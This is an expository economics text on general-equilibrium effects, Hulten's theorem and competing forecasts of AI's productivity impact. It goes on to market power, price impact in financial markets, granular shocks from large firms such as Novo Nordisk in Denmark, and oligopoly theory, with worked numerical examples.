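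The study has little data on the first months after the transfers, when spending probably rose most, and it could not detect a price rise that spread evenly over the area. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board, although the team registered its analysis plans. More important for a larger programme, the money came from donors outside the area. A government that gave cash to every poor household in Kenya would have to tax or borrow for it, and the central bank might react. The experiment's transfers were less than 0.1 percent of Kenya's national output.

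India's public employment scheme offers paid work to rural households. To test a technological reform that made the scheme work better, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomised its roll-out across 157 sub-districts of about 60,000 people each. *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs* (2023) reports that the earnings of beneficiary households rose by 14 percent and poverty fell by 26 percent. Only 14 percent of the income gains came from the scheme itself. An evaluation that counted only the scheme's payments would have missed the other 86 percent, which came mainly from higher private wages and more private employment.

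Private employers hired more people when wages went up, and Muralidharan and colleagues think the likely reason is that landowners had held wages down. Suppose a landowner employs ten people at 100 rupees a day and would have to offer 105 to attract an eleventh. He must then pay all eleven 105, so the extra worker costs him 155 rupees a day (1,155 minus 1,000). If that worker produces 140 rupees' worth of crops, he doesn't hire. If the public scheme then improves until nobody will work for less than 105, he has to pay the first ten 105 anyway. The eleventh now costs him only 105, so he hires, although his daily profit is 15 rupees lower than before the scheme improved.

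Consistent with this account, employment rose more in villages where a few people owned most of the land, and the returns to land fell. Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings* adds that landholders had vehemently opposed the scheme when it began. The spillover helped workers and hurt landowners, so whether it was positive or negative depends on whose income one counts.

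These studies don't support a general rule that effects weaken as a programme grows. In France the job seekers competed for a limited number of jobs, while the Kenyan businesses had room for more customers. A trial with fifty participants would not have shown either fact, because fifty people are too few to fill a city's vacancies or use up its millers' spare capacity.

### Hulten's theorem

Each of these estimates required a full model or an experiment across many local economies. For one kind of question there is a shortcut. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the gain times that industry's sales as a share of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

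d log TFP = Σ λᵢ · d log Aᵢ.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour, capital and other inputs. Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP. If bakeries' sales equal 2 percent of GDP and their productivity rises by 1 percent, total output rises by 0.02 percent.

The calculation doesn't require knowing where the bakers' flour comes from or what else people eat. As in the towns, each price change takes money from one person and gives it to another, so the gains and losses cancel. In an efficient economy, each worker and machine also produces about as much value in its present job as it would in the next best one, so moving a few of them makes almost no difference to the total. That leaves the direct saving, which is 1 percent of the bakeries' costs.

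The theorem gives the total effect but not who gains or loses. It also assumes an efficient economy, so it doesn't cover the landowner who refuses to hire a worker for 105 rupees when the work is worth 140, and it probably doesn't cover the miller with nothing to do.

Even in an efficient economy, the theorem is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare electricity with Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so by the formula a 1 percent loss of productivity in either would do the same damage. Few people would expect the damage to be the same for a large loss, such as the disappearance of half of the country's electricity production, because shoppers can go to another store but a factory can't run without power.

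The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates. Suppose an economy does only legal work, and every case takes 2 hours of drafting and 8 hours of other work, neither of which can replace the other. Drafting is then 20 percent of costs, so the theorem's forecast is 0.2 times the change in the logarithm of drafting speed.

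| Drafting speed | Forecast with a fixed 20% share | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| 2 times as fast | +14.9% | +11.1% |
| 10 times as fast | +58.5% | +22.0% |
| Half as fast | −12.9% | −16.7% |
| A tenth as fast | −36.9% | −64.3% |

For a 10 percent improvement, the forecast is almost exact. For large changes it is too optimistic, whether drafting gets faster or slower, because drafting's share of the cost of a case doesn't stay at 20 percent. The share falls to 2.4 percent when drafting is ten times faster, so little is left to save, and rises to 71 percent when it is ten times slower, so the cost depends mostly on drafting speed.

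The oil crises of the 1970s were a large change of the harmful kind. A barrel cost $3.50 in 1972, $11 in 1974 and $37 at the peak in 1980. Users could not easily replace oil, so spending on crude rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi put the loss of supply at 13 percent, relative to its earlier trend. With the original share, the theorem gives a fall in world output of 1.8% × 13% = 0.23 percent. A better approximation averages the shares before and after the shock:

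½ × (1.8% + 7.6%) × 13% = 0.61%.

The 13 percent is open to dispute, as they acknowledge, but whatever figure is used, taking the changing share into account makes the estimated damage 2.6 times as large.

For the lawyers who draft twice as fast, the same averaging gives 11.4 percent, much closer to the true 11.1 percent than the first forecast. But the method is seriously limited because the later share is known only after the event. Forecasters have to predict that share, which requires knowing how easily people can substitute one thing for another.

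The optimistic bias also appears in slow, beneficial changes. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, its products tend to become cheaper and spending shifts toward industries with slower growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. American productivity gains between 1948 and 2014 added up to 68 percent, but would have added up to about 87 percent if every industry had kept its 1948 share of spending.

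Firms within an industry tend to do the opposite, because customers switch easily between them. When one firm becomes much more productive, it takes sales from its rivals and its share grows, so the theorem underestimates the gain.

### Acemoglu's forecast for AI

The best-known recent use of Hulten's theorem is Daron Acemoglu's forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in April 2024. Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks instead of industries, so the economy-wide gain is the share of tasks that AI affects times the average saving on each.

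MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks his calculation into four numbers. AI could help with tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those, the average cost saving would be 27 percent, and labour's share of the value involved is 53.5 percent. So

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066,

a gain in TFP of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. The 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent, and less than 0.55 percent after an allowance for tasks that are hard to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an early response on an economics blog, stresses that this is the total for a decade and calls 0.71 percentage points a plausible figure.

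Much of the disagreement since then has been about the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. Anton Korinek and four co-authors used a similar one in 2026 for three scenarios, which the AI company Anthropic published. The Stone Center sets them side by side:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
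|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30* | 0.45* | 0.80* |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

*In logarithms: 0.80 means that costs fall by 55 percent.

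Aghion and Bunel's four numbers are 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's. None of these differences is outlandish, but multiplied together they come to a factor of about ten.

For the extreme scenario in the table, the theorem's shortcut of multiplying the four inputs gives 14.4 percent, while Korinek's full model gives 13.4 percent. The shortcut is about 7 percent too high in that model, which is a small error compared with the differences in inputs. In a model with tighter bottlenecks, like the one with the lawyers, the error would be larger.

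Acemoglu took his task-level numbers from studies available in early 2024, which measured the AI systems of that time or earlier, so his 27 percent saving is best read as an estimate for those systems. Hulten's theorem does not imply that the saving will stay at 27 percent for ten years, or that firms will find only 23 percent of suitable tasks worth automating once the systems are better and cheaper.

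The forecast also depends on which effects of AI it includes. Acemoglu distinguishes four channels through which AI could raise productivity, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, which disputes his result. His estimate includes two of them, the automation of more tasks and tools that make people better at the tasks they keep. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) instead model the use of AI to make innovation more productive. This could matter a great deal because a cheaper way to find better methods produces further gains in other industries for as long as people use it, whereas a cheaper way to do a task is a single gain.

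Other corrections lower the estimates. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, summarises a multi-sector study. Its estimates fall once it allows for adjustment costs and for uneven gains between industries, as Baumol's disease would suggest. The estimate for Japan falls the most among the countries compared.

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated a gain of about 1.8 percent a year in American labour productivity. It had its Claude models judge how long people would need for tasks in real conversations, then scaled up the time saved. According to *AI Economics*, Anthropic and Acemoglu use the same accounting framework to get from single tasks to the whole economy. Anthropic later cut the figure by about half because, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the first version had not counted failures. Among requests that programmers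 sent to Claude directly, about 60 percent succeeded when the task would take a person less than an hour, and about 45 percent when it would take more than five hours. Half of 1.8 is still far above 0.07, though labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic also sells AI and so has an interest in a high number, which makes the downward revision somewhat more credible than the original.

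National statistics don't yet settle whether AI is raising productivity. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that American labour productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, and said that earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off (Fortune, 2026). Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026), also saw signs of AI in the revised data. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues, writing as Federal Reserve Board staff in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, that its effect on aggregate productivity looks small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a measure of total factor productivity that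 removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

That figure happens to match Acemoglu's annual forecast, but it covers every influence on productivity in a single year, so it doesn't confirm his forecast. Brynjolfsson's number doesn't refute it either. If AI had raised TFP by enough to explain just a tenth of the extra 1.3 points of growth in 2025, its contribution would be almost twice what Acemoglu predicted for a year, and nobody can yet measure AI's share that precisely. The Federal Reserve economists' interpretation seems safer for the period up to mid-2026, but it offers little evidence about what much wider use would do.

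Acemoglu remained unconvinced by the optimists in June 2026, when he dismissed most of what people write about AI in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect far more from the technology and believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.7 percent, an economy doubles in 15 years.

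Moll and Imas list continued high spending on whatever AI automates as one of the conditions for double-digit growth. This condition again involves the changing share that Baqaee and Farhi describe. If automation cuts the price of some kind of work by nine tenths and people buy twice as much of it, their spending on it falls by four fifths. If total spending stays the same, the next improvement in that work then counts for a fifth as much.

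## What makes an actor large

In these forecasts, the effect of cheaper work depends on that work's share of total spending. Share of total spending is often the wrong way to measure the size of a single company or buyer.

### Four kinds of size

An actor can be large in the market where it sells, in the markets where it buys its inputs, relative to the whole economy, or in its influence over the rules. These often go together, but not always.

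An actor can be large in one way and small in others. The only ferry to a small island has its whole product market to itself, but it employs six people and burns little fuel. A copper mine can't affect the world price it sells at, but if it employs half the adults in a remote town, its hiring decisions set the local wage. A national oil company might sell a few tenths of a percent of the world's oil and employ only a few thousand people, yet produce a third of a small country's GDP. A professional body with a staff of thirty hardly matters to any market as a buyer or seller, but it may write the exam that people must pass to work as accountants.

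Even in the market where an actor sells, a large share doesn't always give it power over the price. Economic theorists call a trader an "atom" if it is big enough to matter individually among countless tiny ones. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* explains Benyamin Shitovitz's 1973 theorem that if there are at least two atoms with the same tastes and the same mix of goods, whatever their sizes, the outcome can be the same as under perfect competition. In his example, a hotel with a hundred rooms loses all its market power because a hotel with three equally good rooms can always offer three of the big hotel's guests a better deal.

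The proof assumes that the big hotel can't replace the guests it loses with those the small hotel turned away, an assumption HET Website itself calls ridiculous. In a real town, the three rooms would fill up and the big hotel could go on charging more. A rival that could quickly add rooms would be a more realistic check on its prices. Market share is therefore little guide to market power unless we also know how much rivals can expand.

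### How far a buyer moves the price

For a buyer, we can work out the effect on the price directly. Suppose a hotel chain buys a share s of all the whiting in a market and increases its purchases by a fraction g. Let p be the resulting percentage rise in the price. Sellers respond by offering ε·p more fish, where ε is the elasticity of supply. The other buyers, who take the remaining 1 − s of the fish, cut their purchases by η·p, where η is their elasticity of demand written as a positive number. The market clears when the extra supply equals the extra demand:

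ε·p = s·g − (1 − s)·η·p,

and therefore

p = s·g / (ε + (1 − s)·η).

The fraction divides the extra demand, as a share of the market, by how readily everyone else produces more or buys less in response.

| Buyer's share | Increase in its purchases | Supply elasticity | Others' demand elasticity | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
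| 50% | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.5% |

(The formula is exact only for small changes. If the elasticities stay constant at 0.1, the 26 percent becomes 29 percent.)

A buyer with 50 percent of a very flexible market can have less effect on the price than a buyer with 0.5 percent of an inflexible one. To tell whether an actor is a price taker, we therefore need to know the elasticities of supply and demand as well as its market share, and these elasticities are hard to measure. Graddy's data on whiting were compatible with a demand elasticity anywhere between about 0.1 and 2. On a single day the fish are already on the dock, so the supply elasticity ε is close to zero. If a chain with 5 percent of the market doubled its order that day, the formula gives a price rise of 2.6 percent with a demand elasticity of 2, and 53 percent with one of 0.1.

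Size in this sense also shrinks with time. In the second row of the table, suppose that boats which used to catch other species switch to whiting, and the supply elasticity rises from 0.1 to 2. The price is then only 2.4 percent higher than it was at the start, even if the other buyers are as inflexible as before. The chain is no longer large in this sense, although it still buys as much fish as it did on the first day.

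While supply is still inflexible, a large buyer has a reason to limit its purchases. Suppose buyers take 2,000 boxes a week at $60 each, and the chain doubles its order from 100 boxes to 200. At the elasticities in the second row, the price rises to about $75. The chain's bill goes from $6,000 to about $15,100, so the extra 100 boxes cost about $91 each. The Indian landowner who would not hire an eleventh worker was in the same position. The other buyers pay roughly $26,000 a week more for slightly less fish, and the chain has no reason to consider that cost.

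### Price impact in financial markets

Traders in financial markets study their own price impact closely because it costs them money. In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published the model that most later work starts from. One trader knows what a share is really worth. Others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Dealers see only the total of all these orders and set the price at their best guess of the share's value. In equilibrium,

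change in price = λ × net order, with λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ).

Here σᵥ is the uncertainty about the share's value and σᵤ is the typical size of the uninformed orders, both measured as standard deviations. If σᵥ is $2 and σᵤ is 100,000 shares, then λ is $0.00001 per share. A net order for 10,000 shares raises the price by 10 cents, and one for 20,000 raises it by 20 cents.

In this model, a purchase raises the price because the buyer might know something the dealers don't. A buyer who knows nothing has the same impact, since the dealers can't tell the difference. A trader's size is relative to the amount of uninformed trading that hides the order, so the same order can be large in a quiet market and small in a busy one.

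Kyle's measure is linear, which means that an order ten times as big moves the price ten times as far. Actual large orders don't behave like this. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), traders split a large order into many small pieces and execute them over minutes or days. The whole order, which researchers call a metaorder, moves the price by roughly

I = Y·σ·√(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the order, V is the volume that the market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility of the price, and Y is a number near 1. Suppose that $1 billion of a company's shares change hands on a normal day, that σ is 2 percent and that Y is 1. An order for $10 million then moves the price by 0.2 percent. An order for $100 million moves it by 0.63 percent, where a straight line drawn through the first figure would give 2 percent.

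In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) ran the most thorough test of the square-root law so far. They had records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for almost eight years, while most earlier studies used the private data of particular hedge funds. They estimated the law's exponent separately for 2,299 cases, each covering one stock in one of two periods. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated markets in which the exponent is exactly one half, their method also gave an average of 0.489, with almost as much spread, so the small shortfall comes from limited samples. The exponent was also about one half for individual traders.

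These results count against two well-known models, one by the economist Xavier Gabaix and three co-authors. Both predict that the exponent differs between stocks depending on how unequal the orders are, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), a newer test covering 178 trading days of Apple shares, finds that a square root fits much better than a straight line. This is weaker evidence than the Tokyo study, because the American data are anonymous and the metaorders had to be reconstructed from the sequence of trades. The test also fixed the exponent at one half instead of estimating it.

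The square-root law has limits for both small and large orders. For small orders, Sato and Kanazawa expect impact to be linear, as in Kyle's model. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, say the law usually holds for orders of up to about a tenth of the volume traded. The law therefore gives little guidance about a fund that has to sell several days' worth of trading volume at once, which is when a trader's size matters most.

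Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. One puzzle is that two orders of the same size have about the same impact even if one trader buys ten times as fast as the other. Bonart proposes an explanation in *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026). If a big buyer left a predictable trace in the price, other traders would profit from it until it disappeared. The remaining impact builds up like a random walk, which typically covers a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

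Bouchaud and colleagues, at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, doubt this. It would require the market to recognise which anonymous trades come from the same buyer, and they consider that implausible. On one reading of Bonart's argument, an isolated order that comes long after the buyer's previous one should not follow the law. This doesn't seem to match their firm's data, though they intend to look again. They favour a mechanical cause, in which the square root reflects the volumes that have to change hands. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports this view with data from Tokyo. Even single small orders follow a square root once the market has had time to absorb them, and their effect then fades. If the cause is mechanical, a buyer would move the price even if everybody knew the buyer had no special information.

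A hotel chain that keeps buying twice as much whiting keeps the price up until supply responds, but a fund buys its shares once, and much of its effect on the price may fade over time.

### Shocks that do not average out

Even the largest American companies are small compared with the American economy. In an economy of N equal-sized firms with independent shocks, the shocks partly cancel out, and the volatility of GDP is the volatility of one firm divided by √N. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) puts the volatility of a typical large firm at 12 percent a year. With a million equal firms, these shocks would make GDP vary by only 0.012 percent a year. Its actual volatility is around 1 percent or more, which is why economists usually look for causes that affect all firms at once, such as wars and changes in policy.

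But firms are extremely unequal. Their sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half as big as the largest, the third is a third as big, and so on. In general, if all firms are equally volatile,

σ(GDP) = σ(firm) × h, where h = √(Σ sᵢ²)

and sᵢ is firm i's sales divided by GDP, the same weight as in Hulten's theorem. A single firm with sales of 5 percent of GDP makes h at least 0.05, however many other firms there are. Its shocks alone then give GDP a volatility of 0.6 percent. Under Zipf's law, volatility falls with 1/ln N instead of 1/√N. Going from ten thousand firms to a million reduces it by about a third, whereas with equal firms it would fall by nine tenths.

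For the United States in 2008, h was 5.3 percent, which gives total factor productivity a volatility of 12% × 5.3% ≈ 0.63 percent. Gabaix argues that standard amplification mechanisms bring this to about 1.7 percent for GDP. He calls this the granular hypothesis because it treats large firms as indivisible grains of the economy. The argument depends on large firms being about as volatile as smaller ones. When Walmart opens more supermarkets, for example, its head office's good and bad decisions affect the new stores too, so growth doesn't make the company less volatile.

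Gabaix measured how much better or worse each of the 100 largest American firms did than large firms in general. He then weighted each difference by the firm's sales as a share of GDP, so a firm with sales of 2 percent of GDP that does 10 points better than the rest adds 0.2 points to the total. The sum of these weighted differences statistically explains about one third of the year-to-year variation in GDP growth.

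The correlation could also arise because large firms respond more strongly than others to interest rates or the oil price. In that case, part of what looks like a firm's own shock is a common one. Gabaix (2011) considers this in *Supplement to "The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations"* and reports in the main paper that better controls for common shocks confirm the result. The one-third figure is still best read as an estimate of how much the largest firms' own shocks could explain.

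Links between firms can also keep shocks from averaging out. A small firm can matter a great deal if many others depend on its product. *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, which uses data on French firms, finds that shocks to individual firms matter about as much as shocks common to a sector or country, and that links between firms are about twice as important as the size of the largest ones. Neary (2009), in *Two and a Half Theories of Trade*, objects that the formal models in this literature still treat each firm as infinitely small when it competes, so they leave out how a large firm uses its size.

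The effect should be stronger in small countries, where a single firm can be a bigger part of the economy. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) find that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies. Gabaix's most extreme example is Nokia, the Finnish mobile phone maker, which contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000. Nokia's worldwide sales in 2003 equalled 26 percent of Finnish GDP.

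### Novo Nordisk and Denmark

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, is a current example that is harder to classify. According to the IMF's *Denmark* (2026), the Danish economy grew by 3.5 percent in 2025 and should grow by 3.7 percent in 2026. Strong pharmaceutical exports have been an important driver, while the rest of the economy has grown more moderately. Danske Bank's *Nordic Outlook* expects 4.0 percent growth for 2026 and describes Denmark as a normal economy with extreme GDP.

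Danmarks Statistik's *Solid fremgang i dansk økonomi i 2. kvartal* (2026) reports that total value added rose by 1.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.7 percent without the pharmaceutical industry. GDP grew by another 0.8 percent in the third quarter. In B.T.'s *Dansk økonomi voksede fortsat i tredje kvartal* (2026), a bank economist says the economy doesn't feel this strong to most consumers and companies.

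Denmark's central bank has had trouble forecasting such an economy. In March 2025 it expected growth of 3.6 percent for that year. By September it expected 2.0 percent, citing slower growth in the pharmaceutical industry, tariffs and revised statistics among its reasons (Danmarks Nationalbank, 2025). The latest figure for 2025 is 3.5 percent, close to the March forecast. In September 2026 the bank raised its forecast for 2026 from 1.8 to 4 percent. *U.S. demand for Novo Nordisk's weight loss drugs is so huge* (Pringle, 2026) attributes this increase to Novo, but the bank's explanation, which the article quotes, also includes faster growth in the rest of the economy and another revision of past data.

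Novo's size as a buyer of labour and other inputs has changed separately from its size in GDP. In 2024 its hiring helped push Danish unemployment close to a record low, and other companies struggled to find workers. In 2026, much of the growth comes from production abroad under Danish ownership, which counts towards Danish GDP. The central bank's governor says this production uses little Danish labour and capital, so he sees no sign of extra pressure on wages or prices. A company can apparently add a lot to a country's GDP with little effect on its labour market.

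A large company can also add more to real GDP than to income. Under an agreement with the American government, Novo gained access to more patients through public health insurance and cut some of its prices by up to 30 percent. If a company sells 40 percent more doses at a 30 percent lower price, its revenue falls by 2 percent (1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98). But its contribution to real GDP, which is adjusted for prices, rises by close to 40 percent.

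The effect on the currency is less direct. Denmark keeps the krone at a nearly fixed rate against the euro. When Novo exchanges some of the dollars it earns in America for kroner, the krone tends to rise. The central bank can counter this by keeping its interest rate below the European Central Bank's, which makes kroner less attractive to hold. BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk's growth camouflages weak spots in Danish economy* (2023) describes this happening. By December 2024 the Danish rate was 0.4 percentage points below the European one, and an economist in BNN Bloomberg's *Danish krone slips after Novo tanks on disappointing drug data* (2024) named Novo's success as one of the reasons. A homeowner with a variable-rate mortgage of 2 million kroner would save 8,000 kroner a year if the whole gap were passed on to her, though only part of that saving would be due to Novo.

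Very little of this feeds back into the market for weight-loss drugs, because Danish homeowners are a tiny share of Novo's customers. Someone forecasting American demand for Wegovy can ignore Danish mortgages, but that demand probably has to be part of any forecast of Danish interest rates.

The krone has weakened since the middle of 2025, according to Nordea. Horn (2026) reports in *Nationalbanken forsvarer kronen* that the Danish central bank sold foreign currency worth 700 million kroner in June 2026, the first time in six years that it had needed to strengthen the krone. The bank did not intervene in July, and Bocian (2026), in *Fastkurspolitikkens troværdighed klarede ærterne i juli*, thought a separate Danish rate rise was still a long way off. In August, however, the bank bought 5.6 billion kroner, and Laurents (2026), in *Nationalbanken har købt kroner for milliarder*, warned of a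 greater risk of more expensive home loans.

All this happened while the pharmaceutical industry was adding strongly to GDP, so Novo's output can't be what mainly moves the krone. The company may now exchange fewer dollars for kroner per dose because of lower prices and production abroad, but investors also buy and sell kroner for many other reasons. Novo is clearly large relative to Danish GDP, but its influence on the exchange rate is much harder to establish, and the earlier accounts of it rest mostly on bank economists' judgement.

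The Rockwool Foundation, a Danish research institute, estimates that halving the pharmaceutical industry's sales would still reduce GDP by 2 percent (Sturm, 2026, *Novo kunne trække væksten ud af dansk økonomi*). That is about half of the growth Danske Bank expects for 2026.

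## Firms large relative to the whole economy

Few of Novo Nordisk's customers are Danish, so the company can ignore how its hiring in Denmark affects demand for Wegovy. A company of that size that sold mainly in its home country could not, because its hiring would change wages across the country and therefore what its customers could afford. Its prices would also change what its owners could buy with their dividends.

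Bonanno (1990), in *General Equilibrium Theory with Imperfect Competition*, quotes Kenneth Arrow on why a monopolist has to know more than a price taker, who only needs to know the relevant prices. When a monopolist changes its price, its customers spend more or less on other goods, and the prices of those goods change. These changes shift the demand for the monopolist's own product and perhaps the cost of its inputs. Arrow wrote that even if it is the only monopolist in the economy, it "has to have a full general equilibrium model of the economy".

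### Wages and customers' incomes

Suppose an island has 1,000 workers who earn $100 a day, and one company employs half of them. Azar and Vives (2021), in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, cite a long-run estimate of 0.59 for the elasticity of labour supply. At that elasticity, if the company wants ten more workers and other employers keep theirs, employment has to rise by 1 percent, which takes a wage increase of about 1.7 percent. The company's daily payroll rises from $50,000 to about $51,860, so each new worker adds about $186 a day. The other employers together pay about $850 a day more for the same workers.

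The Indian landowner who would not hire an eleventh worker faced the same kind of calculation. But the island company also sells to the people whose wages it has raised, so some of the money returns as sales. In *Unemployment in a Cournot Oligopoly Model with Ford Effects*, d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet (1989) call this the Ford effect, because Henry Ford was probably the first entrepreneur to write about it.

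In their model, several firms make the same good. Let c be the share of income that people spend on it, η the elasticity of demand (as a positive number) and s one firm's share of total output. If total wages rise by a dollar and output stays the same, the price has to rise until customers want no more than before. The firm's revenue then goes up by

s·c/η dollars.

With s = 0.5, c = 0.4 and η = 0.8, the firm gets back 25 cents of every extra dollar it pays in wages. A firm with a thousandth of the market gets back 0.05 cents, which it can ignore.

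d'Aspremont and colleagues assume that c is smaller than both 1 and η, so the firm never gets the whole dollar back. A company therefore can't profit merely by putting more of its customers on the payroll. The new workers have to produce something.

They also show that large firms can cause unemployment that no wage cut will remove. Suppose that customers will buy x units at a price of 10 − x dollars, that each unit takes one worker, and that eight people want work. Under perfect competition the price equals the wage. At a wage of $2 customers buy eight units, and everyone has a job. A single seller who pays the same wage makes the most profit by selling four units, so only four people work. If the wage falls to zero, the seller expands to five units and stops, because selling a sixth would reduce its revenue. Three people are still out of work. (Lower wages would also leave customers with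 less to spend, which this example ignores.)

Dividends are income too, and they make the problem circular. A firm needs to know its demand curve to maximise its profit, but demand depends partly on how much profit its owners receive and spend. d'Aspremont and colleagues avoid some of this circularity by assuming that firms account for their effect on wages but treat dividends as given.

Neary (2002), in *The Road Less Travelled*, considers it implausible that firms exploit their influence on national income or economy-wide wages, except in some local labour markets. The American evidence mostly supports him. General Motors and Walmart have never employed more than 1 percent of the country's workforce, according to Azar and Vives, but they often have a large effect on local wages.

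### When no equilibrium exists

Roberts and Sonnenschein (1977), in *On the Foundations of the Theory of Monopolistic Competition*, found that an economy with large firms may have no equilibrium, even if consumers' tastes and firms' technology are ordinary. Bonanno traces this to the shape of the demand curves. A firm's profit can have two peaks, one at a high price with few sales and another at a low price with many. A tiny change in a rival's price can then make the firm jump from one peak to the other. Because of these jumps, there may be no pair of prices at which neither firm wants to change its own price, as equilibrium requires.

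A simpler example shows how this can happen. Two fishmongers have fish that cost them nothing. Each has 10 loyal customers, and another 20 people go to whichever shop is cheaper. Everyone buys one fish and will pay up to $10 for it. If both shops charge $10, either can gain by charging $9.99. The other then charges $9.98, and so on. Once the price reaches about $3.33, the cheaper shop sells 30 fish for about $100, which it could also earn by selling only to its loyal customers at $10. So one shop goes back to $10, the other raises its price to $9.99, and the undercutting begins again.

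Similar jumps occur in the economies that Roberts and Sonnenschein studied, even though those economies have no bargain hunters. Neary (2015) explains in *International Trade in General Oligopolistic Equilibrium* that when a firm is large enough to affect national income, the income effects often make firms' best responses to each other very erratic.

Letting firms choose their prices at random, with suitable probabilities, often restores an equilibrium, but Bonanno describes an example by Dierker and Grodal in which it does not. In their example, the same production plans are compatible with several sets of market-clearing prices, and any rule for choosing between these sets makes prices jump.

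The theory makes no prediction if there is no equilibrium. The 1950s proofs that competitive economies have an equilibrium rest on assumptions about tastes, resources and technology. For economies with large firms, theorists usually also have to assume that each firm's profit has a single peak, which doesn't follow from the other assumptions.

### Profit in grain or profit in fish

Gabszewicz and Vial (1972), in *Oligopoly "A la cournot" in a general equilibrium analysis*, found that when firms are large, the choice that maximises profit can depend on which good serves as the numeraire.

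The numeraire does not affect which choice is most profitable for a price taker. If a crate of fish always sells for six sacks of grain, a fisherman can count his profit in sacks, or divide by six and count it in crates. Dividing by six scales every possible profit equally, so their ranking stays the same.

Now suppose that one company sells all the fish. Customers buy x crates at a price of p = 10 − x, measured in sacks of grain, and each crate costs 2 sacks to produce. Profit in grain is

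(p − 2)·x = (8 − x)·x,

which is greatest at x = 4 and p = 6, where the company earns 16 sacks. To express profit in fish, we divide by the price:

(8 − x)·x / (10 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² − 20x + 80 = 0, so x = 10 − √20 ≈ 5.53 and p ≈ 4.47. The company now earns 13.67 sacks of grain instead of 16, but fish is cheaper, so its earnings buy 3.06 crates instead of 2.67.

The same thing can happen when profit is measured in two goods that the firm does not produce. In an example from Bonanno, a firm with no costs raises its output of good 1 from one unit to two. The money prices of goods 1 and 2 fall from 2 to 1, and that of good 3 rises from 1 to 2. The firm's profit stays at 2 in money, but it rises from 1 to 2 when measured in good 2 and falls from 2 to 1 when measured in good 3.

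Neary replies that the paradox is only apparent, because the real question is what the owners want to consume. Suppose that the fish company's owners pay the same price for fish as everyone else, and that the demand curve already includes their purchases. If they always spend a fraction c of their income on fish and the rest on grain, their standard of living is proportional to profit in grain divided by p^c. The best choice for them depends on c:

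| Share of owners' spending that goes on fish | Crates sold | Price in grain | Profit in grain | Profit in fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 6.00 | 16.00 | 2.67 |
| 1% | 4.01 | 5.99 | 16.00 | 2.67 |
| 10% | 4.14 | 5.86 | 15.98 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 4.73 | 5.27 | 15.46 | 2.94 |
| 100% | 5.53 | 4.47 | 13.67 | 3.06 |

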